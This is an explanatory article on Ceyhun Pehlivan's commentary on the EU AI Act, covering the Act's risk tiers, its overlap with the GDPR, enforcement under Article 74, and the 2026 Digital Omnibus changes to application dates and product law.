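# Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan on interpreting the EU Artificial Intelligence Act

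## Who Pehlivan is and the laws he writes about

Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan is a technology and data-protection lawyer in Madrid. With Nikolaus Forgó and Peggy Valcke, he edited an article-by-article commentary on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and he wrote some of it. Wolters Kluwer published the commentary in November 2024, and a companion volume on AI governance and liability followed in 2025. Lawyers use such commentaries because the Act is long and new, and there are few court rulings on it. A company can easily find the rule on high-risk systems and still not know whether it applies to its product. According to Indigo, in *Tech boutique Cornerstone Counsel launches in Madrid*, more than 90 experts contributed to the two books, including judges of the General Court of the European Union and people from European regulatory authorities.

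### Career

Pehlivan studied law at the University of Geneva and began his career as a paralegal in international litigation at the Swiss firm Lenz & Staehelin, where he worked from 2008 to 2010, according to IE University's *Ceyhun Pehlivan*. He then spent six years at DLA Piper in Madrid, where he qualified as a Spanish attorney and worked on data protection and IT contracts. He first became interested in technology through intellectual property, and one of his early articles, from 2012, was about the plan for a single European patent.

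In 2016 he moved to the headquarters of Philips in Amsterdam. The EU had just adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its law on the processing of personal data, and companies had until May 2018 to comply. Linklaters' *Ceyhun Pehlivan* describes him as head of the data protection and privacy team, leading the programme that put the GDPR and the EU's ePrivacy rules on electronic communications into effect across the group worldwide. IE University gives him the more modest title of privacy and data security legal counsel, but an interview with his publisher, Wolters Kluwer's *From Istanbul to Geneva*, also describes him as in charge of GDPR compliance for all of Philips. Such work involves finding out what personal data each business in a company holds, why it holds them and who receives them.

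He joined the law firm Linklaters in 2018 and stayed nearly eight years, co-leading its Madrid practice in technology, media, telecommunications and intellectual property. His clients included a global bank with a large data-analytics project. He advised a digital-health organisation on its binding corporate rules, the internal code under which a corporate group may send personal data out of the EU. He also worked on cyber incidents and the regulatory investigations that follow them. Nearly all of this was advice to organisations that had to comply with the law, and it seems fair to read his writing with that in mind.

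Pehlivan then founded Cornerstone Counsel, a Madrid boutique law firm specialising in technology, digital and commercial law. Iberian Lawyer reported the launch on 28 April 2026. The firm serves clients in Spain, Portugal and the United Kingdom and, according to Indigo, focuses particularly on data protection, cybersecurity and AI regulation.

He has taught alongside his practice since 2019, when he became an adjunct professor at IE University. He is now also an academic director at its law school, and his courses on technology, data protection and cybersecurity have recently focused more on AI. Since 2022 he has lectured at the University of St. Gallen in a programme for data protection officers, who monitor their organisations' GDPR compliance. He has also chaired the Spanish chapter of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) and served on its European Advisory Board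 in 2021 and 2022, according to the IAPP's *Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan*.

His longest-running editorial project is the *Global Privacy Law Review*, a peer-reviewed journal on privacy, data protection and cybersecurity. Pehlivan proposed the journal to the publisher in 2018, and Wolters Kluwer (2020) announced that it would launch in February 2020 with him as editor-in-chief. The bookseller's page Wildy's *Global Privacy Law Review* lists emerging technologies, the second anniversary of the GDPR, and Japan as the planned themes of the first three issues. The University of Vienna named Forgó, a professor there and later Pehlivan's co-editor on the commentary, among the experts reviewing manuscripts for the journal.

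The interview with Wolters Kluwer dates from just before that launch, before the European Commission had proposed an AI Act. It mostly paraphrases Pehlivan, so it is only a rough guide to his views. He called the GDPR an "excellent piece of legislation" but thought technology had already overtaken it by the time it applied in 2018, because lawmaking takes two to five years or longer. He complained that legislators often do not understand what they regulate, citing the questions members of the US Congress asked Mark Zuckerberg in April 2018. He worried that algorithms could carry the biases of the people who make them and that a few large multinationals could come to dominate AI. He saw both as reasons for careful regulation. He also favoured "privacy by design", the principle that developers should build privacy protection into a technology from the start of research.

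### The AI Act

The EU chose binding rules for AI while regulators elsewhere were mostly issuing ethics guidelines and recommendations, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, including its timetable, through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments kept the basic design, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

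The Act bases duties on risk, which it defines as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Most AI systems are subject to few obligations. The stricter rules are grouped into categories, and one system can fall under several of them.

Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and systems that infer the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added prohibitions on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and on those that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

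High-risk systems are legal, but most of the Act's text is about them. A system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by existing EU safety law, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. It can also be high-risk because it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, policing or border control. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, govern the quality of its data, document how it works, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security.

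Some systems have lighter transparency duties whatever their risk class. People should know when they are dealing with a chatbot. Providers of generative systems must mark synthetic output so that machines can detect it, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must disclose it.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules because they can't be classified by use when thousands of companies will use the same model for different purposes. Article 3 defines them by their "significant generality", meaning that they can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build them into many systems. Their providers must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most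 advanced models may pose what the Act calls systemic risk, in which case its provider must also evaluate it, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

In every layer, a party's duties depend on its role. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, whether for money or free. The deployer uses the system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. If a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, it is the provider and the employer who buys the tool is the deployer. Most of the duties fall on the provider, but the employer has to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the tool and watch how it performs. An employer who puts its own name on the tool, or modifies it substantially, can become its provider and take on the heavier duties.

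The new prohibition on intimate images shows how much can depend on whether someone is a provider or a deployer. A provider breaches it by supplying a system meant for making such images. A provider also breaches it by supplying a general image generator that foreseeably and reproducibly produces them, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. A deployer breaches it only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Someone who uses the same poorly guarded generator for lawful pictures does not breach the prohibition, even if the generator accidentally produces a prohibited image.

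The Act applies to any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and to providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. It exempts purely military, defence and national-security uses, as well as systems built and put into service solely for scientific research.

Much of this comes from product-safety law. Before a lift can be sold in the EU, its manufacturer must show that it meets legal requirements and affix the CE marking. A public authority can check the lift afterwards. The AI Act borrows this procedure and its terms. In the current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, "conformity assessment" means the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the requirements, and the market surveillance authority is the body that already oversees other products. The Act's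 main legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, is also the basis for product law. It lets the EU harmonise national rules so that goods and services can move freely.

Article 1 also covers fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the method borrowed from product safety fits these less well. An engineer can test whether a sensor stops a lift door, but whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly depends on who uses it, on whom, and on what counts as fair, so no marking can settle that in advance.

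### The GDPR

The GDPR protects the people whom personal data describe. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living individual, such as a name, a location trail or a score that a computer has assigned to someone. The law covers nearly everything an organisation does with such data, from collecting them to deleting them, whether or not AI is involved.

Responsibility lies mainly with the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf, as a cloud company does. The controller needs a legal basis for each purpose, and the GDPR lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the individual's interests outweigh them. Stricter conditions apply to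 special categories of data, such as health, ethnic origin and religion. Even with a legal basis, the controller may collect only the data the purpose requires and keep it only as long as necessary.

Individuals have the right to go directly to the controller to get a copy of their data, have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, demand deletion or object to the processing. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Independent data protection authorities enforce these rules, and individuals can also go to court.

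Lawyers class the GDPR as fundamental-rights law because it is based on Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone a right to the protection of personal data. The AI Act mostly requires suppliers to build and document their systems properly, while the GDPR requires a justification for each use of a person's data. A system that has passed its conformity assessment under the AI Act may therefore still breach the GDPR.

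The AI Act and the GDPR apply side by side, so a company has to work out its role under each. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two provisions. The employer with the ranking tool is a deployer under the AI Act and a controller under the GDPR. The software company is the provider under the AI Act. Under the GDPR, it may be a controller for the applicant data it used to train the tool and a processor when it runs the tool for the employer.

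Article 4a, one of the two exceptions, shows why the overlap is awkward. Checking whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority usually requires knowing which applicants belong to it, but ethnic origin is among the data the GDPR protects most strictly. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. The 2026 amendments extended that permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other systems and models.

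### What a legal commentary is for

A commentary explains a statute one provision at a time. For each article, the author sets out what the words mean, how they came to be there, which other provisions bear on them and how courts have interpreted them. Where the text allows more than one reading, the author argues for one. Practitioners use commentaries as reference books, so a lawyer with a question about Article 6 may read only the part on Article 6.

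Pehlivan's interpretation of the Act is not legally binding. The Act's articles are law. Its recitals, the numbered reasons printed before the articles, have no binding force on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The European Commission's guidelines on the Act do not bind the courts either. The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over the meaning of EU law. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, for instance, it held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on it. Since then, commentators who disagree have had to argue that the Court was wrong.

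A commentary has persuasive weight. Judges and regulators may consult it and adopt its reasoning, and they have more reason to do so when a law is new and there are few precedents. Several contributors to Pehlivan's books are judges or regulators, which may make their chapters more credible but doesn't give the chapters official standing.

The legislature can also amend a law after commentators have interpreted it. The 2024 Act defined a "safety component" partly as one that "fulfils a safety function", but did not define a safety function, so anyone explaining the term that year had to work out what it meant. In 2026 the European Union conceded that the wording did not give providers enough clarity. It partly filled the gap by amending the definition so that a component has a safety function where its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. AI that keeps lift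 doors from closing on a passenger plainly has a safety function. AI that only shortens the wait for a lift does not, so it would count as a safety component only if its failure endangered someone.

In a commentary with dozens of authors, each chapter gives its own author's interpretation, which the editors may not share.

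## The commentary and its companion volume

Pehlivan, Forgó and Valcke's *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (2024) came out on 22 November 2024, four months after the EU published the AI Act in its Official Journal. It has about 1,500 pages and more than eighty authors, and covers all 113 articles in order. Some authors evidently began before the law was final. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2024) last checked the web sources for *Article 74* on 4 April 2024, three months before the official text appeared.

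Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, the two members who steered the Act through the European Parliament, each wrote a foreword, which suggests that the book had the goodwill of people close to the drafting.

### Authors and page counts

Besides judges and regulators, the authors include scholars and practising lawyers. Several of the academics come from Forgó's department at the University of Vienna. Three of them, Katarzyna Barud, Clara Saillant and Hande Özkayagan Prändl, between them worked on technical documentation, certificates and the Commission's guidelines. Two other academics, Theodoros Karathanasis and Stavros Tsipras, came through a research chair in Grenoble. Luca Tosoni, who co-wrote two chapters, has worked for the Norwegian data protection authority and a law firm. Pehlivan, then at Linklaters, wrote on nine of the closing articles.

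The editors mostly gave neighbouring articles to the same people. Matthias Schmidl and Andreas Rohner wrote on all seven articles about governance, from the EU's AI Office to the national authorities, and Žiga Škorjanc and Kai Korte covered seven consecutive articles on the bodies that assess products before sale.

Article 5, on prohibited practices, gets nearly ninety pages. Article 16, which lists the duties of providers of high-risk systems, and Article 50, on transparency, get about fifty each, and the definitions in Article 3 get just under forty. The page counts do not always match what a reader in 2026 would think important. The six articles on general-purpose AI models get 54 pages in total, while the twelve on assessment bodies and the authorities that approve them get 92. Article 55, with the extra duties for models that pose systemic risk, gets nine. Article-by-article commentaries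 tend to have this imbalance because they explain each article separately, even when the legislature spread one procedure over twelve.

### Article 74: who checks AI systems

Article 74 determines which authority checks an AI system once it is on the market, and what that authority may demand to see. Under the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019, national authorities inspect products already on sale. Article 74 extends that regulation to AI by treating every AI system as a product, so a software company can't avoid inspection by arguing that its system isn't one. Which authority is responsible depends on the system.

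| AI system | Authority |
|---|---|
| High-risk system related to a product under certain EU safety laws, such as a lift | The authority that already oversees that product |
| High-risk system of a regulated bank or insurer, in direct connection with its financial services | The national financial supervisor |
| High-risk system for law enforcement, migration and border control, or justice and democratic processes, including biometric systems used for these purposes | The data protection authority, or another authority that meets the same conditions |
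| System of an EU institution | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Other systems | The general market surveillance authority |

For products and financial services, a member state may choose a different authority "in appropriate circumstances", provided it ensures coordination.

Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou cover this in nineteen pages. They begin by reprinting the article and three recitals and listing the related articles, laws and cases. They then briefly explain the article's purpose and describe its background in international, EU and national law. After that, they analyse the text, grouping its fourteen paragraphs by subject.

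The ambiguity Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou examine most closely concerns banks and insurers. The financial supervisor is responsible only where the AI system is "in direct connection" with the provision of financial services, and the Act does not explain the phrase. Recital 158 refers more loosely to AI systems that supervised financial institutions provide or use. Under the recital's wording, the supervisor would be responsible for any high-risk system a bank uses, whatever its purpose. The article's wording suggests that the activity matters too, so a system that manages a bank's building or controls the temperature of its computers would stay with the ordinary authority. They call this narrower reading closer to the text, but they don't firmly choose it.

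They could have. The paragraph is already limited to systems that regulated financial institutions supply or use, so the words about a direct connection add nothing on the broad reading. Their examples are also easier than the cases likely to cause trouble. The paragraph covers only high-risk systems, and temperature control will rarely be one, whereas a bank's tool for ranking job applicants usually will. Hiring is not a financial service, so on the narrow reading the ordinary authority would check the bank's hiring tool and the financial supervisor would check its credit-scoring system. On the broad reading, the supervisor would check both.

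It is also unclear which financial supervisors the article refers to. Recital 158 names six EU laws, including those on consumer credit, mortgages and insurance distribution, but Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou can't tell whether the list is complete.

The Market Surveillance Regulation had applied since July 2021, but no national court had yet referred a question about it to the Court of Justice. With little case law to help them, they rely on the recitals, academic writing and the drafting history, comparing the Commission's proposal with the versions that Parliament and the Council wanted. The one judgment they use is from July 2023, when the Court held in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority that authorities must cooperate where their tasks overlap. They infer that market surveillance authorities must likewise work with one another and with the bodies that protect fundamental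 rights.

They go beyond describing the Act's text on inspection powers. An authority can demand the documentation of a high-risk system and the data used to train, validate and test it. It can see the source code only if it makes a reasoned request, needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and has exhausted testing or auditing or found it insufficient. Critics of the draft had worried about trade secrets. They had also pointed out that old data sets might no longer exist, and that keeping them could conflict with the GDPR's rule against holding more data than necessary.

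Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou complain instead that the powers depend on words like "necessary" and "appropriate" without examples of when they apply. Product regulators normally choose which powers to use based on risk, but fundamental-rights bodies are less familiar with this approach. The two authors propose that a possible interference with fundamental rights should itself count as an appropriate reason to ask for source code. This is more advice on how authorities should use their discretion than an interpretation of the words, and an authority would still have to meet both conditions.

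They describe the choice of data protection authorities as mandatory for the sensitive public uses in the table, and question whether offices already struggling with GDPR cases will have enough staff. But their analysis leaves out that the article also lets a member state choose another authority that meets the same conditions, so a government worried about an overloaded data protection office has more options than the chapter suggests.

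They end by predicting that it will be "quite a puzzle" to work out which authority supervises which system, and hope that the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states coordinate, will settle some of the details. Article 74 has not changed since then. The European Commission's *Article 74*, which marks changes made by the Digital Omnibus on AI, shows none as of 27 July 2026. But the Act now has four new articles, 75a to 75d, on the AI Office's own powers, companies' commitments, fines and safeguards, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* lists them. Their chapter is still a good guide to Article 74, but it doesn't cover these newer enforcement rules.

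### Article 17: quality management

Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for building and maintaining the product properly. These must cover thirteen areas, including testing before, during and after development, data handling, serious incident reporting, and who in the company is accountable for what. A provider that already needs such a system under sectoral product law can add the AI elements to it. Banks and insurers largely satisfy the article by following their existing governance rules, but still need the AI Act's procedures for risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

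Karathanasis wrote this chapter, which is about 26 pages long. According to a summary in Chair AI Regulation's *AI Regulation Researchers Contribute to AI Act Commentary*, he compares the article with standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the OECD and with earlier EU legislation. He also clarifies how it applies to financial institutions and public authorities, and explains how a provider shows compliance through conformity assessment. According to the same summary, Tsipras compares the rules on providers with legislation in Canada, Brazil and China. Both chapters, like the one on Article 74, put the law in an international context, so the editors probably gave their authors a common outline.

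Practical guidance on Article 17 has developed faster than the article itself. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes a draft European standard, issued on 30 October 2025, that turns the article into controls a company can implement and audit. AESIA, the Spanish AI supervision agency, has a non-binding guide with practical recommendations until the final standards are ready. The legislature has also amended one paragraph of the article. According to the European Commission's *Article 17*, the requirement to keep the quality management system proportionate to the provider's size now expressly mentions small and medium-sized companies, start-ups and small mid-caps, which are one size above medium-sized companies. A compliance officer setting up such a system today would start with the draft standard and use Karathanasis for background.

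### The companion volume

The University of Vienna announced the companion volume, *AI Governance and Liability in Europe* (Pehlivan, Forgó and Valcke, 2025), on 6 February 2025, less than three months after the commentary. It has 779 pages in two very different parts.

The first part has seven chapters on topics that do not fit naturally into an article-by-article commentary. Marc Rotenberg and Christabel Randolph write on international frameworks, and Catelijne Muller and Jan Kleijssen write on the Council of Europe's AI convention. Nathalie Smuha covers the expert group whose ethics guidelines preceded the Act, and Christof Koolen covers the Act's history. Pehlivan wrote the general introduction to the Act. The last two chapters cover the Act's relation to competition law, data protection and intellectual property, and the training of AI on publicly available data under the GDPR. Newcomers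 to the subject would do better to start here than with the 2024 book.

The second part returns to article-by-article commentary, this time on a proposed AI Liability Directive. The AI Act sets out what companies must do before and while a system is in use, whereas the directive dealt with compensation for harm afterwards. Someone harmed by an AI system usually can't see how it works, which makes it hard to prove that the company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. The proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence and, under certain conditions, presume the causal link unless the defendant disproved it. The contributors explain all nine articles and give each of the nine definitions in Article 2 its own entry.

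Choosing a draft law was risky, and later in February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal. The second part remains useful to anyone studying how the EU might ease the burden of proof in AI cases, but a lawyer advising a client can't rely on it as a guide to current law.

### What the early date cost

The gamble on the commentary itself worked out better. The Act's prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the Commission published its guidelines on them two days later, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. For about ten weeks before the guidelines came out, companies could consult the long chapter on Article 5 by Els Kindt and Catherine Jasserand. The chapter dated quickly because it predates both the guidelines and the prohibitions added in 2026. But the guidelines don't bind the courts,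 so the chapter's arguments may still matter where they differ from the guidelines.

Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou's main text contains small errors that suggest haste. It dates President Biden's executive order on AI to 2022 and the Meta judgment to June 2023, though their own lists give the correct dates, October 2023 and 4 July 2023. These errors don't affect the legal argument, but they are a reason to check details before citing them.

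With more than eighty authors, there is also a risk that two of them interpret the same term differently. For example, an employer that puts its own name on a hiring tool may want to know whether it has become the provider. Lukas Feiler and Beat König explain the definition of a provider, Lutz Riede and Oliver Talhoff explain when someone else takes over that role, and Tsipras explains the duties that follow. Cross-references help, and Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou send the reader to eight other chapters. But most of these references only point to where a topic is covered, without comparing the two interpretations. Establishing an actual contradiction would require a close comparison of the chapters.

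No independent review of the commentary seems to have appeared. Booksellers and libraries mostly repeat the description from the publisher, who predicts that the book will shape how courts interpret the Act. That prediction is hard to test because there have been so few rulings on the Act.

### Later commentaries

Forgó and Feiler both worked on the 2024 book and then wrote a much shorter one with Michaela Nebel, *The EU AI Act* (Feiler, Forgó and Nebel, 2025). It has 501 pages and is aimed partly at businesses looking for initial guidance. It opens with an overview of nearly forty pages and covers the annexes separately, with twenty pages on the list of sensitive uses that make a system high-risk. The detailed duties are cut the most. Article 17 gets four pages, and Article 5 gets about 22. The definitions, however, get about forty, slightly more than in the 2024 book, which makes sense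 for readers who first need to know whether the Act applies to them.

Michèle Finck, a law professor at Tübingen, wrote *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) alone. It also goes article by article, and the publisher promises a "singular, cohesive perspective". A single author is less likely to define a provider one way under Article 3 and another way under Article 25. Finck also covers implementing acts and emerging soft law that came after the 2024 commentary. Her priorities differ too. She gives the definitions nearly 290 numbered paragraphs, but Articles 102 to 109 only two in total. Pehlivan wrote eight separate chapters on those articles.

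Malgieri, González Fuster and colleagues (2026) organised *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* into 37 thematic chapters over 728 pages, rather than strictly following the order of the articles. One chapter examines the Act as both product-safety and fundamental-rights law, and others examine its relation to the GDPR and the Digital Services Act. The difference from the 2024 commentary is clearest on enforcement. Fifteen authors shared Articles 74 to 84 and 88 to 94 in the commentary, whereas one of them, Tosoni, covers all eighteen articles in a single chapter of the 2026 book. That should make it easier to see how the authorities' powers relate to each other, though it leaves him less room to discuss individual phrases such as "direct connection".

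Neither this book, published in May 2026, nor the one by Feiler and colleagues could include the final amendments of July 2026. Malgieri and colleagues at least planned for later changes, such as the Digital Omnibus, with a companion website that tracks them. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), a 1,400-page article-by-article work by an international team, may be a closer competitor to the 2024 commentary. C.H. Beck announced it for about November 2026.

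## Pehlivan's own chapters: product law and application dates

Pehlivan's nine chapters of the commentary cover Articles 102 to 109, which amend older EU laws on vehicles, aircraft, ships and trains, and Article 113, which sets the dates when the AI Act starts to apply. He is the sole author of each, according to the contents list in Pehlivan and colleagues. The chapters are behind a paywall and nobody seems to have quoted from them publicly, so the explanation below is based on the legislation rather than his analysis, and he may read some of the provisions differently.

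### Eight amendments to product law

Annex I of the AI Act lists existing product-safety laws in two sections. The manufacturer of a Section A product, such as a lift or a toy, must comply with the product law, and also with the AI Act's requirements if the product contains high-risk AI. Section B originally covered only transport, where the EU already had detailed approval systems. The Act works indirectly for Section B products, by amending the sectoral laws.

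| Article | Law it amends | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | Regulation 300/2008 | Civil aviation security |
| 103 | Regulation 167/2013 | Farm and forestry vehicles |
| 104 | Regulation 168/2013 | Two- and three-wheel vehicles and quadricycles |
| 105 | Directive 2014/90 | Marine equipment |
| 106 | Directive 2016/797 | Railways |
| 107 | Regulation 2018/858 | Approval of motor vehicles and trailers |
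| 108 | Regulation 2018/1139 | Civil aviation |
| 109 | Regulation 2019/2144 | Motor-vehicle safety |

An AI system in one of these products can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), the Act's test for regulated products and their safety components.

Article 2(2) then removes most of the consequences. In the original wording, which the AI-law archive ETO reproduces, only three parts of the Act applied to such a system: Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109, and Article 112 on periodic reviews of the Act. A provision on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) could apply later. That list doesn't include the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15 or the duties of providers and deployers. A train manufacturer therefore doesn't have to carry out a conformity assessment under the AI Act, even if its AI system is high-risk.

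The requirements can still apply through sectoral law. The European Commission sets much of the technical detail in delegated and implementing acts, which are secondary rules it adopts under powers in the main law. Under Articles 102 to 109 of the AI Act, the Commission must take Articles 8 to 15 into account when it adopts these rules for AI safety components. If it writes a logging requirement into the railway rules, train manufacturers must follow it as railway law, and the railway authorities enforce it.

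The eight amendments are nearly identical, but the original text, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII*, has some differences. Article 102 covers any AI system in aviation security equipment, while the others cover only safety components. Article 105 extends to the testing standards for marine equipment. None of the amendments mentions Article 17 on quality management or the duties of deployers, so the Commission could copy every requirement it has to consider and still leave those out.

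### How strong a duty "take into account" is

The hard question is how far the Commission may depart from requirements that it must take into account.

The Commission probably has a lot of freedom. To take something into account ordinarily means to consider it, not necessarily to adopt it. Under Recital 49, the Commission should respect the "technical and regulatory specificities of each sector" and not interfere with existing approval and enforcement systems. The duty also has no deadline. It arises only when the Commission adopts a relevant act, so the Commission could probably leave the marine rules unchanged for ten years without breaching Article 105.

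But the same recital calls the requirements "mandatory", and the amendments use "shall". In the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union also said it expects that the sectoral acts "will, in due course, incorporate" corresponding requirements. It added Article 60a, which lets member states allow manufacturers to test Section B products in real-world conditions and check them against Articles 8 to 15. Such tests would make little sense if the legislature expected the Commission to ignore those articles.

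The Omnibus's treatment of machinery is probably the best clue. It requires the Commission to ensure, by a fixed date, that the AI Act's requirements "are reflected" in the machinery rules with a consistent level of protection. For aviation, the same law repeats the phrase "taken into account" and sets no date. The legislature presumably used different wording because it meant different things.

A middle reading fits all this best. The Commission must consider each requirement and needs a sector-specific reason to weaken it or leave it out. For example, it could require shorter logs for a device with little memory. It could not ignore human oversight when adopting rules for self-driving cars, and a court could annul an act that ignored it. The Court of Justice has not ruled on this, so a manufacturer can't rely on any of these readings yet.

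### The original dates

The legislature staggered the AI Act's application dates to give companies and authorities time to prepare. The original Article 113, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, with some provisions applying earlier and others later.

The prohibitions applied first, on 2 February 2025, together with the Act's scope, its definitions and the duty of AI literacy, which requires companies to ensure that staff understand the AI they work with. The rules on general-purpose AI models, governance, most penalties and the authorities that approve assessment bodies followed on 2 August 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems with a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, were due on the Act's general application date, as were the transparency duties. High-risk systems related to products had another year, until 2 August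 2027. Recital 178 encouraged providers of high-risk systems to start complying before they had to.

This order left a gap in enforcement. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* corrected the widespread belief that authorities would have their full investigative powers from August 2025. Article 113 set no early date for the market surveillance provisions, so the general date applied. For eighteen months, the prohibitions were binding but authorities lacked the Act's full powers to investigate breaches. A company could not later defend a breach from that period by arguing that nobody had been able to inspect it.

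### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The high-risk rules moved furthest.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, AI literacy, original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models, governance, most penalties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
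| Prohibitions on AI-made intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems with a listed sensitive use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems related to products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Amendments to sectoral laws (Articles 102 to 109) | 2 August 2026 | 27 July 2026 |

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but brought Articles 102 to 109 forward by six days. These articles took effect when the Omnibus did, so the Commission already has to take the requirements into account.

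The European Union said the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards for compliance and many of the national authorities meant to supervise providers were late, and because keeping the original date would have increased costs without good reason. The European Commission's own record supports part of this. It should have issued guidelines on which systems are high-risk by February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were still under consultation in May.

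The European Commission first proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The final law has fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around these more easily, but the rules will start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Parliament and the Council had hoped to agree on the change in late April 2026 but still disagreed about the products in Annex I. They reached a deal in May. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) reports that the Council adopted the law on 29 June and that it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

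The delay makes job applicants and borrowers wait another sixteen months for safeguards that the EU had already decided they needed. It also puts companies that spent money preparing for August 2026 at a disadvantage to competitors that waited.

Moving the date also has a less obvious drawback, because Article 111 exempts older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply stays outside them unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy before the date can go on selling identical copies for years. The Omnibus gave providers another sixteen months to bring systems under this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but systems for private employers have no such deadline.

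The delay in the standards is a good reason to give providers more time, but a much weaker reason to exempt more of their products permanently. The legislature could have postponed the duties but kept August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems. Systems sold between then and December 2027 would have had to comply from the later date.

Lawyers should check these dates against the law itself. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* has the new dates for the high-risk rules, but its answer on older systems still uses 2 August 2026 as the cut-off. It also gives public authorities until 31 December 2030, almost five months longer than Article 111 does.

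### Aviation and machinery

The change to aviation was small. Article 108 had already added the "taken into account" instruction to several articles of the civil aviation regulation, and the Omnibus added it to seven more. The European Union called this a technical correction, needed to make the Commission consider the requirements across all the relevant aviation rules.

The rules for machinery changed much more. Machinery was in Section A, so the AI Act would have applied directly to, for example, an AI system that stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close. Manufacturers would have had to follow both the AI Act and the 2023 Machinery Regulation. The European Union thought the two might overlap, so it moved machinery to Section B. Article 2(2) now limits which parts of the AI Act apply to machinery, as it does for cars and trains.

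In return, the Commission has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect more of the AI Act than the transport rules need to consider, including quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can follow those written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that it meets the corresponding machinery requirements.

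The Commission must adopt the delegated acts by the deadline. If they are late, the robot arm will be subject only to the existing machinery requirements, because Article 2(2) already excludes it from those in the AI Act.

The legislature chose a milder solution for the products that stay in Section A, letting the Commission limit specific AI Act requirements where the product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission must adopt rules on this by 2 August 2027.

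### A braking system and a hiring tool

The Act can apply quite differently to a self-driving car in which an AI system controls the brakes than to software that screens job applications and ranks the candidates.

The braking system is a safety component because its purpose includes preventing collisions and its failure could kill someone. A public authority must also approve the type of car before sale, and this outside assessment makes the system high-risk under Article 6(1). The Omnibus wouldn't change that result. Under its new Article 6(1b), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), even software that only adjusts braking to save energy would count if a fault might stop the car from braking properly.

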